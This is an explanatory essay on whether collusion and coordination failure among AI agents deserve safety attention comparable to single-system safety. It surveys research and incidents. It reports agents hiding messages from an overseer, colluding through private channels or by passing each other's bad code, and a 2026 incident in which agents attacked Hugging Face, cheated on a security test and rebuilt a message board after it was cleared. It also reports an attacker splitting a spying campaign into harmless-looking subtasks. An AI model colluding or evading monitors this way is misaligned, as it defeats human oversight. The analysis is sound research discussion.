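# Collusion and coordination failure among AI agents: should they rank with single-system safety?

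## What collusion and coordination failure mean among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or placing orders, usually with software tools. Two or more agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Agents in such a system can cause harm by failing to act together, working against each other, or colluding, which means cooperating at someone else's expense. Coordination risk is the umbrella term for all three.

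Most AI safety work tests and trains one system at a time. Some researchers hold that failures between agents deserve comparable attention. Others reply that making single systems safe comes first, or that it is too early to worry about groups. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other because several key terms, especially "collusion", have loose everyday meanings.

### One agent, one task, one score

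*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts to achieve goals. Counting agents is harder than defining them, because a customer-service product may consist of five models that exchange messages but appear to the customer as one system. In the formal treatment in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a collection of agents can be treated as one larger agent, but the safety of each part does not guarantee the safety of the whole. It therefore matters a good deal whether testers test the individual agents or the whole collection.

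Safety testers usually test one model at a time. Single-system safety is work that makes one AI system behave as intended when tested alone, including its robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. A tester gives a model a task in a simulated setting, records what it does and reduces the record to a score. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a recent example, generates scenarios automatically, uses four language models to judge each episode, and averages the judgments into one rate of unsafe behaviour per model. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models stayed below 40%, and the agent running on Llama-3.3-70B had the highest rate.

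*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) lists what another tester needs to repeat a single-agent run: the version of the environment, the task, the agent's configuration, the settings that govern how the model picks its words, and the random seed. For a group, the framework replaces one agent's sequence of actions with the joint record of all agents' actions and messages. A single-model score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure what two copies of a model do once they can write to each other. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) attributes this gap to current methods' assumption that a single model operates under direct human supervision.

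### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their goals agree. When we want cooperation, the failure is miscoordination if the agents' goals are the same and conflict if their goals only partly agree. When we don't want cooperation and get it anyway, the failure is collusion, whatever the goals.

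Small payoff tables make the differences visible. In each cell below, the first number is what agent A gets and the second is what agent B gets, and higher is better. Suppose two self-driving cars must clear a path for an ambulance:

| | B pulls left | B pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cars get the same payoff in every cell, so neither has any reason to cheat. They can still fail, because there are two good outcomes and the right choice for each car depends on what the other does. (Miscoordination requires that the agents rank the outcomes identically, which excludes two agents that want a prize only one can win.) The cars can solve the problem by talking, with one announcing its move and the other following. For that reason, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, except where there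 is no time to talk or talking takes too many resources.

They also staged a version of the ambulance case. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and trained one on American rules, which have drivers yield to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which have them yield to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios (77.5%), while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The result shows that competent drivers can block an ambulance when they follow different conventions, but the experimenters built in the clash, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often such clashes will occur on real roads.

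Conflict has a different structure. The payoffs below are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give them. Imagine that two agents with different owners draw on the same limited resource, say a shared fishery:

| | B holds back | B takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A takes all it can** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

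A does better by taking whether B holds back (1.5 rather than 1) or takes (0 rather than −0.5). B can reason the same way, so both take and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had held back. Talk alone doesn't help, because each agent gains by breaking its promise. A binding conditional commitment ("I hold back if and only if you do") would help. Repeated play can also help, because the prospect of later retaliation makes taking less attractive.

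Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome among agents with partly differing goals where someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfished lakes. In a benchmark they describe, groups of language models managed a fishery, a pasture and industrial pollution, and even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is dated, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource remains. Better communication tends to fix miscoordination, whereas more capable agents may just be better at pursuing a conflict.

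For collusion, keep the payoffs and change the story. The agents now set prices for two rival shops, and a third number shows what buyers lose compared with the competitive price (the buyers' numbers are illustrative):

| | B keeps its price high | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 1, 1, −3 | −0.5, 1.5, −1 |
| **A undercuts** | 1.5, −0.5, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The agents face the same payoffs as at the fishery. Mutual restraint still earns them 1 each, but the buyers now lose 3, so everyone together is worse off by 1. At the fishery we would have wanted the agents to move from the bottom right cell to the top left, but here we want them to stay in the bottom right.

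Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can cause these failures: private information; network effects, where a small change in which agents are connected alters the whole group; selection pressures in training or the market that reward bad behavior; feedback loops between agents that keep adapting to one another; difficulty making credible commitments; goals or abilities that emerge in the group but that no single agent has; and new opportunities for attackers. Some of these do harm even when no agent is competently pursuing a goal, as when one agent's mistake spreads through a network. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a plain-language summary from February 2025, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

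### Cooperation judged from outside

The two agents' own payoffs don't distinguish the price-fixers from the prudent fishers, so we call the price-fixers colluders because of the third number. We judge cooperation among people in the same way. Students sharing answers are learning together if they do it in a study group but cheating if they do it in an examination. Dafoe and colleagues list sharing answers in an examination among the forms of cooperation that productive societies forbid, along with price-fixing and peer reviewers soliciting payment from authors.

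Collusion can harm an outsider without costing them money. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it. Their owner benefits if they exchange notes to fix a bug, but if the reviewer passes bad code because the writer will return the favour, the review no longer works as a check. This case especially worries safety researchers because many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one system to monitor another and depend on the two not cooperating.

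It follows that nobody can detect collusion by looking for cooperation. The auditor needs a statement of what the group was for. Nakamura and colleagues build this into a definition. Let F measure how well the whole group does its intended job. A subset S of at least two agents is then "Δ-collusive" if its choices pull F down by at least Δ from the level the group reaches in normal operation:

F(normal operation) − F(S deviates, the others act as usual) ≥ Δ

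The definition doesn't require proof of intent, which makes it easier to apply to software. On its own, though, it would also classify two merely clumsy agents as colluding, so the researchers also measure who benefits. They calculate each agent's regret, meaning how much better it could have done by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed fixed. They then subtract the suspects' average regret from that of the other agents. A positive result means the suspects did better than the others by this measure. A language model also reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

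Agents collude explicitly when they communicate, and tacitly when they observe and respond to one another's actions without messages or an agreement. For example, a shop's software might answer every price cut by a rival with a cut of its own until the rival stops. Monitoring messages can't reveal tacit collusion, because there are no messages to read, and it can miss explicit collusion too. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid messages inside innocent-looking text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. They also doubt that the line between explicit and tacit will hold for AI, since two agents can behave alike because of a common cause, with no exchange between them. Copies of one model are the obvious candidates. If neither copy is responding to the other, "collusion" seems the wrong word, however similar their behaviour.

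It also matters whether anyone asked for the collusion. If a trader instructs two agents to rig an auction, the offence is an old one and the trader can be held responsible. Collusion that nobody requested is a newer worry, and the evidence for it is weaker. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents in a cooperating team a private channel and comparing the results with those of teams that had only a public one. They did this once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to maximise the pair's own reward.

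| Change from the teams with no private channel | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models where the pair's advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models where the message score rose by 1 or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is only slightly more than the half or so of models that would show some rise by chance if the private channel made no difference, and in the uninstructed runs the team's overall work suffered little. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. In one of the uninstructed messages they print, an agent claims a task and urges its partner to pick another to avoid duplicates, which most people would call good teamwork. The instructed runs give clearer evidence, although there too some agents planned in text to collude and then often chose innocent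 actions.

### What a group incident can prove

Hammond and colleagues leave out of their survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. That is a sensible rule, and applying it to a real case takes a measurement. The interaction effect is the difference between two rates:

interaction effect = (rate of harm when the agents can affect one another) − (rate of harm among the same number of isolated agents)

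A group of agents should be compared with the same number of agents working alone, because adding agents raises the chance that at least one does harm, even if they never interact. Suppose that an agent working alone does something harmful in 1% of runs. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 isolated agents does harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can then talk to each other and harm still occurs in 63% of trials, the interaction effect is zero. Someone who saw only the second experiment would truthfully report that a group of individually well-behaved agents caused harm most of the time.

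Copies of one model with the same instructions in the same environment may also all make the same mistake at once, which is a correlated failure. From outside, this looks like collusion, but it can happen among agents that have never communicated. The remedy is to fix the model's flaw, since breaking up the group would achieve very little.

A single incident therefore can't establish an interaction effect, because there is no matching observation of the same agents apart. This applies to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nakamura and colleagues cite it in connection with agents that collude through message boards. Logs can help if they show one agent changing course after reading another's message, but someone still has to estimate what the agent would have done without it.

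Researchers often skip the comparison. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, warns that a failure in a multi-agent setting can be mistaken for evidence that the failure depended on interaction. After auditing 44 evaluation and benchmark works, it still lists interaction-specific comparisons as an open problem. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) comes closer to the required design. In one condition, a single agent receives a harmful request directly. In the other, the request goes to a principal agent that may delegate it to a subordinate. The failure rates in the two conditions can be compared, but two agents also have two chances to go wrong, so a strict control would need two isolated agents. The ambulance experiment does not measure an interaction effect, because the cars interacted in both conditions and only their training differed.

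The effect can also be negative. Agents that check one another's work may do less harm together than apart.

### How the question arose, and what "first-class" would mean

Computer scientists have studied groups of artificial agents since the 1970s, mostly to make them work. Two long papers from 2020 turned the subject towards safety. In June, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described the use of AI as delegation and classified it by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems involved. In single/single delegation, one person or unified institution hands a task to one system, and in multi/multi delegation, many people hand tasks to many systems. Most of the technical research then cited as relevant to catastrophic risk concerned the single/single case, but Critch and Krueger doubted that this case would last. In what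 they called the multiplicity thesis, they argued that once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share of control over it, and both its makers and their rivals will have reasons to produce more like it.

Whether anyone needs to prepare for multi/multi delegation in advance is a separate question, and Critch and Krueger considered both answers. One reason for optimism is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A pessimist can cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms helped to send the stock market into a sudden plunge. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent would be the better guide. They made the value judgement that it is wise to think through the technical problems before the world needs the solutions.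 They did not say that this work ranks above or equal to any other research direction.

In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field called cooperative AI and distinguished it from alignment, the work of making a system's preferences match what its human principal intends. They called alignment a "vertical" problem between a person and a machine, and cooperation a "horizontal" problem between several parties whose wishes all count. They briefly discussed collusion as a possible downside, but conjectured that broad gains in cooperative skill would be good on the whole. By 2025, Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion as one of their three main failure modes.

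The current dispute is over whether coordination risk should be a first-class problem, with its own tests, thresholds, staff and budget, or be addressed only where other work happens to cover it. The tests would run the agents as a group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a sandbox that holds all the agents in the configuration they will have in use, over many rounds, because these failures take time to develop. To measure the effect of interaction, testers would also have to run the agents in isolation. A threshold would be a test result, set in advance, at which a developer holds back a release or limits how many agents may share an environment. Dedicated staff would be responsible for this work, and its budget couldn't be diverted to single-model testing if that testing overruns.

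*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts multi-agent risks in a separate category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes "Multi-Agent Stability" a separate principle and calls for companies that deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even where evaluators have judged each agent safe. Endorsing the principle would not require a company to assign staff to it.

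Ranking collusion and coordination failure with single-system safety wouldn't require spending equally on both, or believing that groups of agents are more dangerous than single systems. Someone who accepts that agents collude could still oppose this ranking if they think safer individual models would remove most of the harm.

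## The case for treating coordination risk as a problem of its own

To justify giving coordination risk its own tests, staff and budget, it isn't enough to show that agents can fail together. The failures have to matter, work on single systems has to leave many of them in place, and researchers need some prospect of reducing them. Lewis Hammond, research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation and lead author of the 2025 survey of multi-agent risks, outlined the case in a talk in December 2023. He made three points, but the last combined two claims that can fail separately, so it is clearer to list four premises:

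1. Advanced multi-agent systems are coming soon, including in high-stakes settings.
2. These settings carry risks that differ in kind from those of a single agent.
3. Too little work addresses these risks.
4. Researchers have ways to make progress on them.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as still relatively rare, although some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. They expected the number of groups to grow because agents that adapt and act without waiting for a human have a competitive advantage, and because a developer that has trained one model can run millions of copies of it.

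In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), William Anderson, a researcher at the Foundation, described three prominent cases from the previous year. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinated across test runs that the testers meant to keep independent. A hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. Two of the three happened during testing, so they show that multi-agent systems exist but are weak evidence of how much high-stakes work depends on them.

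Measured by tests and funding, coordination risk gets little attention. Anderson found almost no multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, and The Context's *DeepMind Bets on Multi-Agent Safety* (2026) puts a new international funding call at up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which followed a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, adds that current governance frameworks can't handle system-level risks. Whether coordination risk gets too little attention depends on how much it deserves. Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems and partly to the fact that even one advanced system is far from safe. A sceptic could use the second explanation to argue that researchers are perhaps right to concentrate on the simpler problem, since nobody has solved it.

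Some evidence, much of it from other fields, suggests that progress is possible. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too sharply, and Hammond and colleagues cite work suggesting that a smaller minimum price step may weaken the incentive for trading algorithms to collude. They also suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that each can acquire a reputation. They acknowledge that experiments with many copies of a leading model are expensive, and that it is hard to build a test environment realistic enough for the results to carry over.

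The conclusion depends on the claim that the risks differ in kind. If safe agents always made safe groups, the spread of agents would be a reason to spend more on making each agent safe, since that would protect the groups too.

The claim that coordination risk is a problem of its own has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that some harms require at least two agents, which is true by definition because an agent can't collude alone. The strong reading is that much of the harm would remain even after developers had made each agent safe, and only this reading supports a separate programme of work. Hammond and colleagues take a position in between. They say that work on single systems "will not necessarily" address the risks, and their survey also covers risks that are merely much harder to manage with many agents.

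They do give examples that point towards the strong reading. Agents that faithfully serve owners with opposed interests can still end up in conflict. An error that is tolerable in one agent can compound as it passes through a network. Several models that testers judged safe separately can carry out a cyberattack if someone divides it into innocent-looking steps. Anderson calls safety often "non-compositional", meaning that a group may lack the safety properties its members have. There is less evidence for the most alarming version, in which a group acquires goals of its own. Hammond and colleagues call this speculative, and they knew of no case among advanced agents.

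Four other arguments bear on the strong reading, but some of their authors are connected through Hammond's survey. Akbir Khan co-wrote it, as did two of the Google DeepMind researchers who argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group, and Anderson works for the Foundation that published it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem.

### What other agents change

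In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir Khan supposes that a developer has already aligned a single agent, and asks what could still go wrong. (Robert Kirk acted as a semi-adversarial critic, and the views are mostly Khan's.) He compares the agent to a child who starts school in perfect agreement with its parents, who can check every evening what it has learned. In this analogy, single-system safety keeps the child in agreement with its parents when it is the only pupil, but most classes have thirty.

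Some familiar safety problems get harder when a system interacts with other agents. One is making the system robust to unusual or hostile inputs. Developers look for inputs that make it misbehave and train it on them. When other agents are present, developers have to search over combinations of situations and the agents' behaviours. If there are 1,000 relevant situations and two other agents can each behave in 100 ways, there are 10 million combinations. The other agents also react, which can set off feedback loops like those behind the flash crash or the runaway prices that sellers' algorithms once produced for books on Amazon.

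Simulating the other agents doesn't fully solve this. A training method that searches for the worst case will tend to produce simulated agents that never cooperate, so the agent being trained prepares for much more hostile conditions than it will face in deployment.

Communication between agents also makes interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, harder. Researchers usually start from a decision they already know about, such as a model labelling a picture as a hot dog, and try to explain it. With communicating agents, they must first notice that two agents have begun to use a code, and if they can inspect only one agent, they see only half of the conversation. Khan draws on experiments in which agents learned to communicate by trial and error and rarely developed anything like human language.

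That worry looks weaker now that agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language. Khan anticipated this and argued that a code could still develop in some obscure part of an ordinary channel. Anderson gives a newer reason for concern. Developers now train agents to assist a coordinating agent with limits on the length and number of their messages, which rewards terse writing that people may find harder to read.

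Khan also describes problems that a single agent doesn't face. When agents' interests partly conflict, each agent has to tell the others apart from its surroundings. For example, a child who gets wet in the playground needs to know whether it is raining or a classmate has a water pistol, because the child can reason with a classmate. In experiments, learning agents struggle to settle into cooperation, and they seldom escape mutual defection once they fall into it.

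None of the remedies Khan considers is complete. People can set up impartial institutions, but they tend to do so after a disaster, and members still gain by cheating. Developers can train agents to be altruistic, but others will exploit them. An agent can try to shape its rivals' behaviour by rewarding and punishing them, but the methods Khan reviewed worked only when the agent knew its rivals' internal parameters or how they learned.

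The last problem Khan raises is that an agent's goals can drift as it copies other agents. Suppose an agent's goals lie within a small distance, ε, of what its makers want. It meets a rival that generates more energy by damaging the environment. The rival looks roughly aligned to the agent, so the agent copies the method and its goals shift a little. The rival then copies the agent. If each round moves the agent by up to ε, ten rounds can take it 10ε from where it began, although no single step looked large. Its makers would miss the change if they compared the agent only with its most recent version. They might catch it by comparing the agent with a fixed standard, provided they can tell real alignment from apparent alignment, which Khan sees as the difficulty.

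Khan says his argument assumes that AI capabilities improve over months or years rather than days, that systems keep learning after release, and that many competing systems have similar abilities. When he wrote, the rivals included DALL-E 2 and Imagen, two image generators from 2022. If one developer pulled far ahead, its systems would have no peers of similar ability. Another objection is that other agents can't corrupt an agent whose network stays fixed after release. Khan answers that the text an agent reads can be enough, since the wrong prompt can make a helpful language model toxic without further training.

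The evidence since then is suggestive. One OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. But Anderson thinks the agents probably wouldn't have found the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He also reports a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which the spread of bad ideas between agents was easy to mitigate, at least for now.

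A more basic reply to Khan is that a harder robustness problem is still a robustness problem. A team that already works on single systems could add other agents to its tests. His points about robustness and interpretability therefore make a better case for widening single-system safety than for treating coordination risk separately. Bad company is a borderline case, since an agent that another agent can corrupt was arguably never robustly aligned. Mixed motives are different because training an agent to cooperate requires somebody to decide which cooperative outcome the group should reach, and the owner of one agent can't decide that for everyone.

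### Catastrophe through competition

Khan's agents go wrong because of the other agents they interact with. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes catastrophes that no single person or machine causes. His main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that firms which don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another, and too quickly for banks and regulators to follow. Meanwhile people receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time everyone understands that the firms' objectives don't include human survival, the firms are too well defended to stop, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

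Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate as well, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones give way. The ending is the same each time, because if somebody blocks one route, competitive pressure leads there by another. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member.

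Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains it in terms of roles. To understand such a failure, we would look at the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, before looking at what a particular firm did. That changes the remedy. Developers could give every system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or governments and companies could reduce the competitive pressure and cooperate more with one another. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary.

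The argument requires that each company's software serve its owners well enough that they keep it, while the combined effect is still ruinous. When readers pressed Critch on how this could happen, he described boards of directors that meet regularly to check that their automated chief executive is still doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so each board gives them up to keep pace with its rivals, though it wishes the others would keep theirs. As in the fishery, the competitors together deplete a shared resource, in this case human oversight.

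The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system that drifts away from what its owners want is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so better alignment of single systems would prevent the disaster. Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that many small shortfalls add up. If each interaction goes well with probability 0.9999, the chance that a million all go well is 0.9999^1,000,000, or about 4 in 10^44. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the errors as independent. It also leaves out any correction along the way, and economies survive many small mistakes because people notice some of them.

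The story has another weakness as a test of the strong claim: a reader can blame the catastrophe on the companies' true objectives instead of on competition. Critch describes those objectives as opaque networks of parameters that developers had tuned for productive business practices.

Critch's shorter story about a "flash war" shows the structure more clearly. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. He accepts that a more reliable detector would make this less likely, but the policy of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause, and no improvement to one country's detector would remove it. The result is the same in a variant where humans read the detector's output and give the order themselves.

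Hammond and colleagues cite some real precedents. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to overrule it but chose to trust it. These cases show how a rigid commitment, or too much faith in a machine, can turn an error into a disaster. They don't show that competition would erode human control across a whole economy. Critch offers a plausible mechanism for that but doesn't measure how strong it is.

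### General intelligence spread across a group

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most plans for its arrival are based on one very capable model controlled by one developer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI might first appear in a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

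Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, then assembles the results. The group can produce the report even though no single member could. They think economics will favour such groups. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy a cheaper one that is good enough, and a market of specialists develops. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other let a coordinator find the right specialist.

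If they are right, much of current safety practice has the wrong target. A developer can test a model before release and hold it back if it crosses a threshold, but no developer owns a network that formed by itself. There may be no clear date on which the network became dangerous. The change could be gradual, or it could follow suddenly from a better method of dividing work among existing agents.

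Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for it by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, how quickly new combinations yield new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. They propose defences including monitoring, regulation, and markets with built-in safety rules, kept separate from the open internet. They also keep baseline safety for every agent, so single-system work remains one layer of defence even if this hypothesis is right.

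The hypothesis assumes that individual agents stay uneven in their abilities. The paper, published in December 2025, said that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Individual models have since handled much longer ones. In the financial report example, one agent with permission to search, read documents and run code could now do all the work, since each of the three specialists was limited mostly by its access to tools. If general models keep improving, the first AGI may well be the single system that existing safety plans expect.

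Tomašev and colleagues argue that specialists would still have a price advantage, because even if the leading models became much cheaper, a custom model might be slightly cheaper. That advantage could sustain a market, but it doesn't follow that the market would reach general intelligence before its most capable member did. They also point out that agents can exchange information far faster than people in an organisation can, and that a coordinator can deal with every member without layers of management.

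In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, swarms (large groups of agents in a shared environment, often copies of one model) found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working alone, once the experimenters adjusted for how much text the agents processed. The gain from using more agents in that experiment seems to have come from extra computation rather than coordination. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond and can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

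The timing of the risk is also uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues compare the adoption of agents to that of electricity, where companies had to reorganise before they saw much benefit. If fitting agents into a business remains expensive, the network of agents will stay sparse and the danger will come later. If common standards make it cheap, the network could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. They say their framework is for a future network, not today's agents. Monitoring such a network would also require information about deployed agents that outsiders and rival developers may not have, as Hammond and colleagues observe.

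### Why rogue swarms might be ambitious

Anderson claims that a rogue swarm will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form it, and will be more dangerous for that reason. He gives three mechanisms, loosely following earlier work by Hu and Mallen.

Anderson calls the first mechanism *formation*. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, intelligence and access than one agent is likely to have, so an agent with such a goal has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 1% of agents have ambitious goals and recruit ten times as often as the rest. They would then start 0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1), or about 9%, of all swarms. A swarm would be about nine times as likely as a randomly chosen agent to have started with an ambitious goal, but more than 90% of swarms would still start with a modest one. The mechanism can therefore work as Anderson describes without making the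 typical swarm ambitious.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents seem to have looked for others mainly after getting stuck on their task. Anderson reads this as consistent with formation, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a blocked agent seeks help however small its goal. He answers that as models improve, they will get stuck less often on modest goals, so the agents that still get stuck will mostly be the ambitious ones. That could well happen, but people also give harder assignments to better models, and an agent can get stuck on one of those without having ambitious goals.

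Anderson uses *drift* to mean a similar process inside a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, an agent has more reason to spread the ones that call for more influence. He labels this part speculative, and the incident counts against it, because by his account the swarm kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its own security test. Agents that try harder to spread a goal also may not succeed. He leaves open whether each attempt to spread an ambitious goal would persuade more agents than an attempt to spread a modest one, and whether an ambitious goal could spread to the systems that monitor the agents.

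*Selection* works on whole swarms, because any shutdown, deliberate or accidental, leaves behind those that are hardest to find or quickest to re-form. OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson adds that accounts of such incidents will probably enter the training data of later models and might make those models slightly more inclined to form swarms.

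Anderson's argument is weak where it moves from persistence to ambition, inferring that swarms which survive will be more covert and persistent, "and thus more ambitious". Agents with nothing else to do can pursue a small goal very persistently, and the one swarm known to have come back after a shutdown was seeking test answers.

Anderson himself says the incident gives mixed evidence for his claim, and he expects the mechanisms to strengthen as agents become more capable. A fair test would need many swarms with different goals, and a record of which ones grew and which survived attempts to stop them. The Hugging Face incident involved one swarm, and its conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those evaluations and was using models with weakened refusals, so the swarm met very little of the deliberate policing that is supposed to select among swarms.

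## The case for making single systems safe first

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had weakened refusals, so it is natural to think OpenAI should have fixed the individual agents before worrying about the group. Some alignment researchers think, more generally, that most of the harm groups of AI systems could do would disappear if each system reliably did what its owner wanted.

People who would put single-system safety first don't assume that there will be only one powerful AI. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world in which AI systems "of all sorts of shapes and sizes" do much of the work. One commenter on *Utopia in the Fog*, an essay that urges more attention to futures without a single dominant AI, expected many superintelligent systems but thought this hardly affected the importance of alignment research.

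Supporters of making single systems safe first can argue that aligned agents could coordinate at least as well as people do, and that agents unwilling to do harm won't collude to do it. They can also argue that no arrangement of unaligned agents is safe, and that progress on coordination wouldn't teach anyone how to align an AI.

### Aligned agents and human institutions

In 2021, Paul Christiano commented on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes an imagined scenario where automated companies gradually push humanity aside. He agreed that the world would be better if people struck mutually beneficial deals more often, and that AI research aimed at making cooperation easier can be worthwhile. But he thought that "the coordination problem amongst reasonably-aligned AI systems is very similar" to the one among humans. He therefore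 preferred work on existing people and institutions to two technical fields Critch had recommended: multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error alongside one another, and computational social choice, which studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

If Christiano is right, an agent that serves its owner well can use contracts, courts and treaties on the owner's behalf, as a lawyer does, and may be able to improve these institutions. In the same discussion, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could ask their aligned AIs to design more cooperative AIs. She wanted more research on the question, but found it plausible that solving single-system alignment would be enough.

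Carl Shulman applied the same reasoning to governments. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world economy of over $130 trillion. Shulman argued that these powers could reach a deal because there were so few of them, and that they could be quite cautious and still stay ahead of everyone else. If their AI advisers honestly told them that a catastrophe was coming, they would have the same motive to prevent it as they have to avoid nuclear war. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway, but thought they probably wouldn't.

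Critch worried that competition rewards whoever gives up human values for speed. Christiano responded by estimating how slowly this would happen. In Christiano's example, the average owner of capital reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on things people care about. Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The simplest model, in which wealth's growth rate is proportional to the share of income reinvested, gives an even smaller loss. The second owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so they keep 69% of their original share. Christiano concluded that competition alone is too weak to destroy what people value, unless alignment itself turns out to be hard.

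Critch replied that small advantages add up, and that a ruthless business culture could spread because its rivals would copy it. Christiano asked why that culture would have been ahead initially. He also asked for a concrete example, such as how American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their two countries could. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but didn't develop the example.

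If AI agents coordinate the way humans do, that is only partly reassuring, since humans have fought world wars and caused fisheries to collapse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges (2021) argued that bargaining between aligned systems could still fail catastrophically, and that people can't safely leave this problem to the AIs. He thought that today's developers are better placed to solve it than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. One possible reason is that parties can more easily agree on a fair rule before they know who will have the stronger bargaining position.

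Another participant in the discussion of Critch's post described a version of his flash war in which each country's military AI sincerely but mistakenly advises its leaders that making the rigid threats is the best strategy. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting the result. The participant answered that leaders might trust the systems because they had done well at other tasks. Finding out whether that trust was justified would require testing how the systems bargain with each other, which is multi-agent research.

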